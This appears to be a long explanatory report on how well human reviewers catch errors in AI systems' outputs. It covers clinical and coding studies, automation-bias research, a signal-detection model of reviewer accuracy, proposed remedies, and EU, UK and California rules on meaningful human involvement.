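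Penda, like naviHealth, pushed its staff to agree with an algorithm. But at Penda, independent physicians rated the results, so the study could show whether greater agreement came with fewer errors. The physicians worked from written records, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only fairly well on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, whose model powers the tool, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

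A later trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026), measured patient outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated the tool's effect at between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. The tool may therefore help a little, but the trial could not confirm it. Experts rated the AI group's diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly than the other group's.

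The trial also measured how officers responded to red alerts. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of them and judged 918 to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases. It therefore considered at least 521 of the 805 partial or complete departures unjustified, even if the 716 included every case in which an officer followed the advice fully.

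In this setting, the more common problem was officers disregarding good advice. The researchers had added no incentives to use the tool, which may partly explain why officers followed so little of its advice. Stronger pressure to use it might have improved care, but it might also have led officers to follow more of the 42 poor alerts.

### Developers who no longer read all the code

Software developers increasingly hand whole coding tasks to AI agents. In principle, developers should be able to check the result well, since they understand the subject and can run the program.

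*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they oversee AI agents. Most put effort into the beginning and end of a task. Before the agent started, they restricted what it could touch, agreed on a plan with it and divided large jobs into small ones. Afterwards, they reviewed the finished code. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and those who did tended to skim its log.

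Developers often found an agent's finished code harder to review than their own. One developer spent a long time trying to change a font size because they had not written the code. When an agent fixed one problem, it might also have changed something elsewhere, so developers felt they had to review everything again.

Many developers took shortcuts. Some assumed that an agent with a sensible plan had followed it, and others took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Agents sometimes write those tests too, so the same misunderstanding could affect both the code and the tests. How carefully developers checked depended on the job. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

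The researchers and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, and the interviews took place in summer 2025. The developers described what they do, but the interviews did not measure how many errors they catch.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added to the product. The study covers 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

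The company reached its goal after ten months, by which time about 90 per cent of pull requests carried a label attributing them to AI. The total number had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
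| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests grew so much. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

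Code quality did not clearly decline. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Automated reviewers may have caught errors that people no longer looked for. People who approved changes without comment may also have read the code carefully and found nothing to correct.

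However, a team undoes a change only after someone notices a problem with it. The researchers consider their results evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain.

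## Why do reviewers miss errors, and what helps them catch more?

Reviewers miss errors partly because the system is usually right, which gives them good reason to rely on it. They also overlook rare events, lose concentration, and often have too little time or nothing to check the output against. The most promising remedy is to let reviewers quickly compare each output with an original document. Training and confidence scores have helped less consistently. A reviewer who objects too readily can also leave more errors than the system would have made alone.

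### A system that is usually right

People come to rely on a system that keeps helping them. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, an opinion piece that gives no figures, Spatola (2026) describes his own research, in which people relied more over time on AI systems that gave direct answers than on ones that supported their own deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made them less able to detect even obvious errors. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*.

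*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of earlier experiments, concludes that people become complacent about automation when manual work competes with it for their attention. Skitka's students faced this competition because they had to track a target while monitoring gauges. Skitka reports that nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six of the aid's wrong instructions. The aided students tracked the target no better than the unaided students, so any attention they saved on the gauges did not improve their other work.

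Relying on a good system is often sensible. Suppose a caseworker gets 80 per cent of yes-or-no claims right, the system gets 96 per cent right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 claims, they will disagree on 224, and the system will be right on 192 of these and the caseworker on 32. If she always accepts the system's answer, she will make far fewer mistakes than if she always keeps her own, but she will catch none of the system's errors. To be useful, she has to recognise the 32 claims where the system is wrong and she is right, perhaps because she has read a document in the file and can see that the system did not take it into account.

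*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) notes the irony that organisations often introduce AI hoping it will decide better than human experts, then ask those same experts to oversee it.

### Errors that hardly ever happen

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in images made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. They also decided much faster that an image contained no tool when tools were rare, which suggests they gave up searching sooner.

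People also seem more likely to miss a particular kind of target if it rarely appears. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Similarly, a caseworker who often corrects the system's income figures may keep checking income but fail to notice that a consultant's letter is missing, even if the system makes many mistakes overall.

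Some of these misses may be slips rather than failures to see. In a later laboratory experiment, people caught their own mistakes when they could correct their last response. An office could hold each approved letter for a few minutes so that the caseworker can withdraw it, which would take her almost no time. But the people in these experiments weren't checking AI, and a wrong recommendation may be harder to recognise than a hammer.

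### Attention that fades

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants where machines ran the process and a human operator watched for trouble. Bainbridge argued that automation could add to the problems with human operators instead of removing them. She wrote that nobody, however motivated, can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little is happening.

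Bainbridge's evidence came from Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s. In the best known, people watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps and pressed a key whenever it made a double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour. The decline was gradual, so half an hour is only a rough guide to how long people can watch reliably. She concluded that an automatic alarm would have to watch for rare faults, but that somebody would then have to notice if the alarm failed.

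Boredom and reliance can reinforce each other. Gouraud (2017) notes that operators who think a system hardly needs them put less effort into monitoring it, and that their minds may then wander. The problem is most obvious for someone who watches a system and waits for an alarm, like PHTI's clinician at Level 3. A caseworker has to act on every claim, which may help her stay alert, but approving two hundred similar recommendations in a row is much like passive monitoring.

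### Too little time and nothing to check against

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave 12 people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers. That is about 15 seconds per answer, including comparing it with the sample solution. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline marks. The workshops explored how people approach oversight and did not examine how many errors they catch.

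More time helps only if reviewers have information that could reveal an error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong, which can be hidden by several things, including badly designed screens and too little viewing time. A one-page summary that leaves out the consultant's letter contains no such cue, however long the caseworker studies it. The hotline staff in Allegheny County, by contrast, had other sources to consult.

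Background knowledge also takes time to build. Bainbridge observed that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a machine has had no such preparation and must act on very little information. A caseworker who receives one difficult claim after a morning of automatic approvals would be in a similar position.

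### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

A reviewer can raise her catch rate simply by objecting more often. If she tossed a coin to decide whether to reject each recommendation, she would catch about half of the wrong ones but also reject about half of the right ones.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory to separate a reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well she tells wrong outputs from right ones, from her response threshold, which determines how readily she objects. A reviewer who decides by tossing a coin has no sensitivity and a low threshold. An expert who objects only when she has proof has high sensitivity and a high threshold, and might catch a smaller share of the errors than the coin-tosser.

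In the standard version of the theory, each output gives the reviewer some degree of suspicion. Wrong outputs tend to cause more suspicion than right ones, but the two bell curves overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between their centres:

*d′* = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*),

where *c* is the catch rate, *f* is the false-alarm rate, and *z* converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The video experts in *EduPanel*, with rates of 44 and 10 per cent, had a sensitivity of about 1.1. The coin-tosser's is zero.

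The causes of missed errors probably affect reviewers' sensitivity and their threshold for objecting differently. When errors are rare, reviewers mainly become slower to object and stop looking sooner. A missing document lowers sensitivity, because right and wrong outputs then look alike. Telling staff to be more suspicious would lower their threshold, but they would still lack the document.

### How many errors remain after review

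Suppose that a decision has only two possible outcomes and that every objection reverses it. If the system is wrong in a share *p* of cases, the reviewer leaves *p*(1 − *c*) of all cases wrong because she misses the error. She also turns (1 − *p*)*f* of them from right to wrong. The error rate after review is therefore

*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

If the system is wrong 4 per cent of the time and the reviewer performs like the video experts, she misses errors in 2.2 per cent of cases and creates new ones in 9.6 per cent. The error rate rises from 4 to 11.8 per cent. As before, the errors she corrects must outnumber those she adds, so review helps only if

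*f* < *cp*/(1 − *p*),

which here means a false-alarm rate below about 1.8 per cent.

She could try to get there by objecting less often, but she would then catch fewer errors too. The table shows what the standard theory predicts for 1,000 outputs, 40 of them wrong:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 1.1, objects readily | 44% | 10% | 18 | 96 | 118 |
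| Sensitivity 1.1, objects less | 18% | 2% | 7 | 19 | 52 |
| Sensitivity 1.1, almost never objects | 2.5% | 0.1% | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| Sensitivity 2.5, objects seldom | 57% | 1% | 23 | 10 | 27 |

With a sensitivity of 1.1, she could not remove even one error per 1,000 outputs on balance, whatever threshold she used. Asking her to be stricter or more lenient would therefore achieve very little, and she needs a better way to tell wrong outputs from right ones.

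The office can also have a second person check her objections before they take effect. In the first row of the table, she objects to about 114 outputs, and only 18 of the objections are right. Suppose the second person upholds 90 per cent of the correct objections and 10 per cent of the mistaken ones. The final error rate is then about 3.4 per cent, slightly lower than the system's rate alone. At ten minutes per objection, the second check takes about 19 hours per 1,000 claims.

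The second check removes most of the harm from false alarms, but it cannot catch errors that the first reviewer accepted, so even a perfect second reviewer would leave 2.2 per cent of claims wrong. The check also helps less if the second reviewer tends to side with the first. If she upholds more than about 16 per cent of the mistaken objections, the office would do better without any review.

Decisions with more than two possible outcomes are harder to correct because a reviewer may know that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one, as happened with the aquarium passes.

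### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, according to a Stanford analysis that Spatola cites. They work best when following the explanation takes less effort than doing the task unaided, and when people have a real incentive to check.

This fits the contrast between the law students, who could check a quoted passage in seconds, and the clinicians in Jabbour's study, whom explanations barely helped. But nobody tested the debt assistant without its quotations, so something else may also have helped the students. Explanations can also give reviewers false confidence, as the rows of green tick marks may have done for those checking the web-browsing agent.

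A confidence score could help a reviewer decide where to spend her time. Suppose that 30 of the system's 40 errors fall among the 200 outputs with the lowest scores. The system is then wrong on 15 per cent of that group. A reviewer who catches 44 per cent of errors could wrongly flag almost 8 per cent of the correct outputs there before her false alarms outnumbered the errors she caught, compared with 1.8 per cent across all the outputs. She would also have five times as long to check each output. But the other ten errors would go unchecked, and more would if the system often gave high scores to wrong outputs. Sterz and colleagues report that confidence scores and training have both had inconsistent benefits.

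### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

A caseworker who forms her own view before seeing the AI's recommendation can compare the two. Her first answer also gives the office a record of what she thought without the AI, which makes it easier to interpret how often she later agrees with it.

The evidence that this method improves decisions is less clear. The video experts worked this way and still missed more than half of the planted errors, and in the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI helped doctors whether its opinion came first or second. Spatola found that people relied more on AI when it gave direct answers than when it supported their deliberation. That is some reason to prefer the slower method, though he compared kinds of assistance, not the order in which people saw an answer.

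This remedy is slow because the caseworker does all her old work and then compares her answer with the recommendation. If she needs 20 minutes to judge a claim and five to check a recommendation, each claim takes 25 minutes instead of five. An office could use the remedy on one claim in ten, which would raise the average to seven minutes, or only for decisions that would be hard to reverse.

### Planted test errors

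In airport X-ray screening, software inserts images of weapons into the scans of real bags and then shows the screener whether she spotted them. A benefit office could plant wrong recommendations among the real ones in the same way, as long as the software withdraws them before any letter goes out.

Planted errors give reviewers feedback, which they otherwise seldom get, and make errors less rare. Wolfe's results suggest that this could help, but his team compared targets in 1 per cent of images with targets in 50 per cent, and no office would plant errors in half its claims. The game gives more reason to think that planting a few errors could help, because players did far better on items that appeared just over 1 per cent of the time than on the rarest ones. The office should therefore plant the kinds of error that its staff hardly ever see.

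The tests also measure the catch rate, but a precise estimate takes time. Planting 20 errors among 1,000 recommendations adds about 2 per cent to the workload. If a caseworker catches nine of them, her true catch rate could plausibly be from about a quarter to two-thirds. With 200 planted errors, the estimate would be accurate to within about seven percentage points. Someone also has to recheck a sample of her objections, because planted errors don't measure false alarms, and a caseworker could score well by objecting to almost everything.

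### Smaller caseloads and shorter spells

Smaller caseloads are the obvious remedy for reviewers who have 15 seconds per answer, but they are costly because they require more staff. If caseworkers spend ten minutes on each claim instead of five, it takes twice as many of them to process the same number of claims. The Straits Times article mentions an eight-month study at an American technology company, where a surge in productivity from AI came with fatigue, burnout and weakened decision-making.

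Extra time does not guarantee better checking. The people who reviewed the web-browsing agent often spent several minutes on an answer and still missed almost half of the wrong ones. The office should probably spend any extra time reading the original file, where reviewers can see what the system left out.

Mackworth's results suggest that people should also monitor for shorter periods. Rotating staff is easy if each claim can be reviewed on its own, but harder if the next person needs a quarter of an hour to understand what is going on, as Bainbridge's operators did.

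### Training

General training about AI has not reliably prevented automation bias. A group of doctors in Pakistan were still misled by faulty advice after half a working week of such training. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it.

Skitka tested training in a second flight study, which also compared two-person crews with people working alone. Students who learned about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions, but they missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce. This makes sense, because a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to question. Two people together did no better than one, so adding a second person is not much use if both are looking at the same aid.

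Training on the particular system may be more useful than a general warning. The Straits Times article credits aviation with teaching pilots how each mode of automation works and can fail. It also credits aviation with having pilots fly by hand now and then, which also guards against gradual skill loss. An office could show new caseworkers twenty of the system's real mistakes in an afternoon. It would need to update the list whenever the system changed.

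### Making reviewers justify their decisions

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students relied less blindly on an automated aid when they expected to answer for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students telling friends from enemies in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was 60 per cent accurate made more mistakes than those whose aid was 80 per cent accurate, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

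Accountability did not work so well on professionals. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) held airline pilots accountable in simulated flights, the pilots' performance did not change significantly, perhaps because they already felt responsible for the aircraft. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but careful people may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

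The pilots also tended to remember seeing cues that had never appeared. So a reviewer's later account of why she agreed with a system is weak evidence that she checked its output. It would be better for her to note, while the file is still open, which page she relied on.

If a caseworker has to explain her decision only when she overrides the system, agreeing is easier, and agreement targets like those STAT reported at naviHealth would add to the pressure to agree. The office could require an explanation for every decision, which at one minute per claim would take about 17 hours per 1,000 claims. It could instead require one for a random tenth of claims, chosen after she has decided. That would take less than two hours per 1,000 claims and still give her a reason to check every claim.

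## When does human oversight count as adequate?

Researchers tend to consider human oversight adequate if the reviewer can prevent harm. Courts and regulators mostly look at whether a person genuinely took part in the decision. These tests can lead to different conclusions, because a caseworker may study a whole file carefully and still approve the system's mistake. None of the laws below clearly requires an organisation to show that its reviewers catch errors.

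### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues start from the view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if she has causal power (she can change the outcome), epistemic access (she knows enough to see when and how to change it), self-control (she controls her own attention and actions) and fitting intentions (she wants to do the job properly).

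A reviewer lacks causal power if her objections don't affect the outcome. Sterz and colleagues call choices that have no effect "pseudo-options" and give the example of a stop button that doesn't work. In the benefit office, a caseworker might click "disagree" on a refusal on Friday, but if nobody reads objections until Monday, the system will still send the letter overnight. An auditor could test this by entering objections to some test claims and counting how many change the outcome before the letter goes out.

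Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and deal with it. A caseworker who sees only a one-page summary lacks it if the summary leaves out the consultant's letter on page 41 of the file. She doesn't need to know how the model works as long as she can see what it overlooked. An auditor could take 40 wrongful refusals discovered on appeal and check whether the caseworker's screen showed the decisive fact in each case. If it did in only 10, reading the screen more carefully would have prevented at most those 10.

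Self-control includes being able to stay attentive. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles could be so dull that a normal person's mind would wander, and that severe lack of sleep could also make a reviewer ineffective. The auditor could plant test errors throughout the day and compare the catch rates in the first and last hours of a shift. A large drop would suggest that the shifts are too long, even for diligent staff.

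The researchers' most extreme example of unfitting intentions is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrides high rankings for people of colour. Ordinary conflicts of interest are probably more common. A personnel manager whose job is to invite the strongest candidates may be reluctant to correct unfairness in the hiring software if that means inviting people who look weaker on paper. Managers can also create a conflict for overseers by setting targets for agreement with the system, like those STAT reported at naviHealth.

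An auditor can compare what happens to reviewers who object with what happens to those who agree, even though she can't observe their intentions. For example, she can check whether only the reviewers who object have to write a report. Sterz and colleagues warn that such a requirement may discourage overrides.

The conditions may also affect one another. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the drone's crash than people who had a choice. The experiment measured how people felt, which may differ from what they knew. Still, a caseworker who believes that her objections change nothing has little reason to read the file closely.

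Faas and colleagues think satisfying, motivating work could make overseers more likely to have fitting intentions, although it won't stop someone determined to misuse the role.

The four conditions are more useful for explaining why oversight fails than for certifying that it works. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much a particular setting needs. A caseworker who can overrule the system, open the original file, stay alert and try in good faith to catch errors might still catch only a third of them. Whether that is enough depends on how often the system is wrong and how many correct recommendations she overturns.

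### Oversight by more than one person

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework by 20 researchers who drew on a 2025 seminar in Germany, builds on these conditions but defines effective oversight by its results. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

They describe three ways to achieve this, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, she identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, she relies on the system when it is right and intervenes when it is wrong, ideally so that the two together do better than either alone.

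An office that claims to have human oversight could mean any of these, and each needs different evidence. For a handover, the office would have to show that the system recognises the cases it can't handle and that a caseworker is ready to take them. For error detection, it would have to measure how often caseworkers catch the system's errors and how often they flag correct outputs as wrong. To claim full synergy, it would also need to know how the system and the caseworkers perform separately, and most of the experiments on human review would not have supported that claim.

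The framework also distinguishes between a reviewer who lacks the relevant information, one who fails to notice it, and one who misreads it. If consultants' letters never reach the reviewer's screen, the office has to give her access to the file. If the letters appear in small print beneath a large red "refuse", the office should redesign the screen. If she doesn't understand them, it should train her.

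Much of the framework concerns people other than the reviewer. It recommends at least three layers of oversight: real-time oversight of individual outputs, systemic oversight of how the AI behaves across many cases, and compliance oversight to enforce laws and contracts. A caseworker who sees one claim at a time is unlikely to notice that the system refuses people with fluctuating conditions twice as often as it should. An analyst who studies a year of refusals might notice. Developers could then retrain the system, and a compliance officer could insist on it if the developers didn't act.

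The researchers turned the framework into a template and completed it for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This finding is useful, but the researchers did not test whether organisations that use the template do less harm. They also consider testing whether human oversight meets legal requirements an open problem, partly because the legal criteria are hard to express in measurable terms.

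### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted legislation. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that people keep the discretion to overrule the machine, and the most demanding require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that all three approaches depend on abilities that people have mostly failed to show, and he doubts that training and better design can fully solve this problem.

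Restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to avoid, because an agency can add a reviewer who approves everything. Rules that preserve discretion depend on people knowing when to use it. But in Green's reading of the evidence, people usually depart from algorithms in the wrong cases and often follow them when they shouldn't. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

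According to Green, none of the policies that call for meaningful oversight defines it. They typically call for reviewers to be able to override the system, to understand it, and to weigh all the relevant information without relying too much on the system. But Green cites studies in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check.

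He makes the more serious charge that oversight rules help flawed systems get adopted. Without a human reviewer, officials would have to ask whether an algorithm was good enough to make decisions alone. Once they promise that a person will check its output, they may feel able to skip that question. The Austrian employment service, for instance, praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that informs what help jobseekers receive. When critics raised concerns, the service called it only a "second opinion" that staff had to review.

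Green finds the same contradiction in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, at sentencing. It required warnings alongside the score and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to show judges a score that may never change a sentence.

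Green also criticises guidance that treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really deciding. Suppose the benefit office's system gets 980 of 1,000 yes-or-no claims right, and a regulator expects caseworkers to override 10 per cent of its recommendations. Even if their 100 overrides corrected all 20 errors, the other 80 would turn right answers into wrong ones. He thinks an agency should improve a system that needs many overrides, or stop using it.

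### Evidence before adoption

Green proposes that an agency justify a system in writing before using it, and that the public review and approve the justification. The agency would have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that any human oversight works. Green doesn't want to remove human reviewers and let algorithms run by themselves.

Green would ban some uses of algorithms as inappropriate, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate the algorithms became. For other uses, he considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make most or all of the decisions that need little discretion. People would decide alone if the decision needed a lot of discretion and the algorithm was untrustworthy. In mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could bring in the algorithm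 only if research showed that it improved their decisions.

To show that oversight works, researchers would first study how laypeople use the algorithm in a laboratory, which is quick and harmless, and then how practitioners use it. The agency would adopt the system only if the results suggested that people could check the algorithm as expected. It would keep monitoring its staff's use of the algorithm afterwards, since judges, for example, have changed how they use risk scores over time.

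This would change the order of a staged programme. The benefit office would have to test recommendations before they affected any real claimant, instead of introducing them on the assumption that caseworkers will catch the mistakes. The main difficulty is that laboratory results may not carry over to a job where errors are rare and the working day is long. Green's continued monitoring helps with this, but only once the system is affecting real people.

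### What imperfect review is worth

Sterz and colleagues warn against dismissing human oversight just because it is imperfect. Reviewers who miss some errors can still be useful. Green acknowledges that staff at the Allegheny County hotline compensated for many faulty scores. Law students checking debt cases caught most of their assistant's mistakes. If a caseworker stops even a third of the wrongful refusals, those claimants can pay their rent.

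Catching some errors is not enough if the reviewer introduces more than she corrects. The office could limit the damage by letting her overturn refusals but not approvals. Her false alarms would then cost the office money, but they would never take income away from a claimant the system had approved. This suits only decisions in which one kind of mistake is clearly worse than the other.

People also want someone to appeal to. Errors are probably easier to catch on appeal than in routine review. The woman with the back injury knows her own case and can point to the letter on page 41 that the summary left out. People with a good case are also more likely to appeal, so the official who hears appeals sees errors often, whereas a caseworker may see an error in one of every fifty claims.

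Green objects to relying on appeals because they put the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to appeal. At the 0.2 per cent appeal rate that families allege in the nH Predict lawsuit, an office that made 1,000 wrongful refusals would receive about two appeals.

Appeals are a good reason to keep someone who can reopen a case, even after a system starts deciding alone, but they don't show that it is worth having a caseworker approve every refusal beforehand. Green's demand for evidence also largely holds despite the defence of imperfect review, because an office can measure how many errors its reviewers correct and how many they add.

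### The European Union's rules

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

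The rule's scope therefore depends heavily on the word "solely". In the Spanish data protection authority's view, the rule still covers a decision that a person has approved only as a matter of routine, which closes some of the loophole that Green describes. Two sets of judgments have narrowed it further.

The first case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A woman who had been unable to get a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method, and argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, there would be a gap in applicants' legal protection, because the lender often can't explain the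 score and the company that calculated it could say it hadn't made the decision.

An organisation therefore can't rely on the mere presence of a loan officer at the end of the process. But how to measure whether she draws strongly on a score is unclear. The German court that referred the case found that a low score leads to refusal in almost all loan applications. That alone doesn't show that lenders draw strongly on the score, because careful lenders would also agree with an accurate score.

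The other judgments came from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in April 2023, in lawsuits that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had shut drivers out of its app for alleged fraud and said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court held that Uber had not shown the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. In the Ola case, it applied Article 22 to automated decisions that included financial penalties for drivers. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) also links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

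The Uber ruling is important for any office that relies on a reviewer's signature, because Uber had to prove that the review had substance. It might not have had to prove that its reviewers were any good at spotting false accusations of fraud.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, addresses the quality of oversight more directly. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate to the circumstances, the people in charge must be able to:

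- understand the system's capacities and limitations and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 adds that organisations using the system must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The EU agreed in 2026 to delay these duties. They now start in December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

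Sterz and colleagues, who studied a nearly final text of the AI Act, find that Article 14 covers much of what a reviewer needs to know and be able to do, but little about her intentions. It also omits that she may need to understand the system's inputs as well as its output. They describe the article's list as a loose collection that mixes very concrete items, such as a stop button, with very vague ones. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since teaching the students in Skitka's study about it prevented only some of their errors.

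Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to be effective, and a court might decide that reviewers who miss nearly every error don't meet that requirement. The Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards, which could specify how to test reviewers. Sterz and colleagues worry that the Act's vague wording gives the standards bodies too little guidance.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

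The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Mondaq's *UK Data Protection And Privacy Reform Goes Live* (2026) describes the change as a move from prohibiting automated decisions, with exceptions, to permitting them with safeguards. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment on the decisions, challenge them and obtain human intervention.

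The stricter approach still applies to sensitive data such as health records. The woman's claim depends on her doctor's notes, so a British benefit office would have less freedom to automate it than a claim it could settle from payslips.

A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". To judge this, organisations have to consider how far profiling, such as a risk score, produced the result. For example, according to the ICO, an insurer that bases a premium on a risk score is making an automated decision unless somebody is meaningfully involved. The law firm Wiggin reports that the ICO's draft guidance also interprets "decision" broadly.

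A ranking or screening tool may therefore make legally significant decisions even though its owner considers it preparatory. Edwin Coe, another law firm, calls CV screening and the ranking of job candidates a textbook example. According to Chambers, the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions. Many of them had described their tools as decision support, Inside Privacy reports. Thirty employers are too few to establish how common this is, but the findings show how an organisation can automate a decision without noticing.

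The ICO consulted on its draft guidance until 29 May 2026. In an accompanying impact assessment, the ICO (2026) acknowledged evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently. It planned to finish the guidance later that year, but it is unclear whether it has. A separate code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is unlikely to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

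The British reform changes the incentive that worries Green. Under the EU rule, an organisation without an exception needs a human reviewer to make the decision lawful, which gives it a reason to appoint one who does very little. A British organisation that doesn't use sensitive data can admit that its system decides alone and provide the safeguards instead. This is more honest than a sham review, but people's protection then depends more on whether they complain.

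### California's rules for businesses and employers

California has two sets of rules, and neither fully applies yet. The state's privacy agency has adopted regulations on automated decision-making technology, and businesses already using it must comply from 1 January 2027. The regulations cover significant decisions by larger private companies about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care, so they would not apply to a public benefit office.

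The regulations define human involvement unusually clearly. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, must analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. If she meets these conditions, the rules on automated decisions don't apply to the business. Otherwise, the business must generally tell people about the system and let them opt out, or in some cases appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

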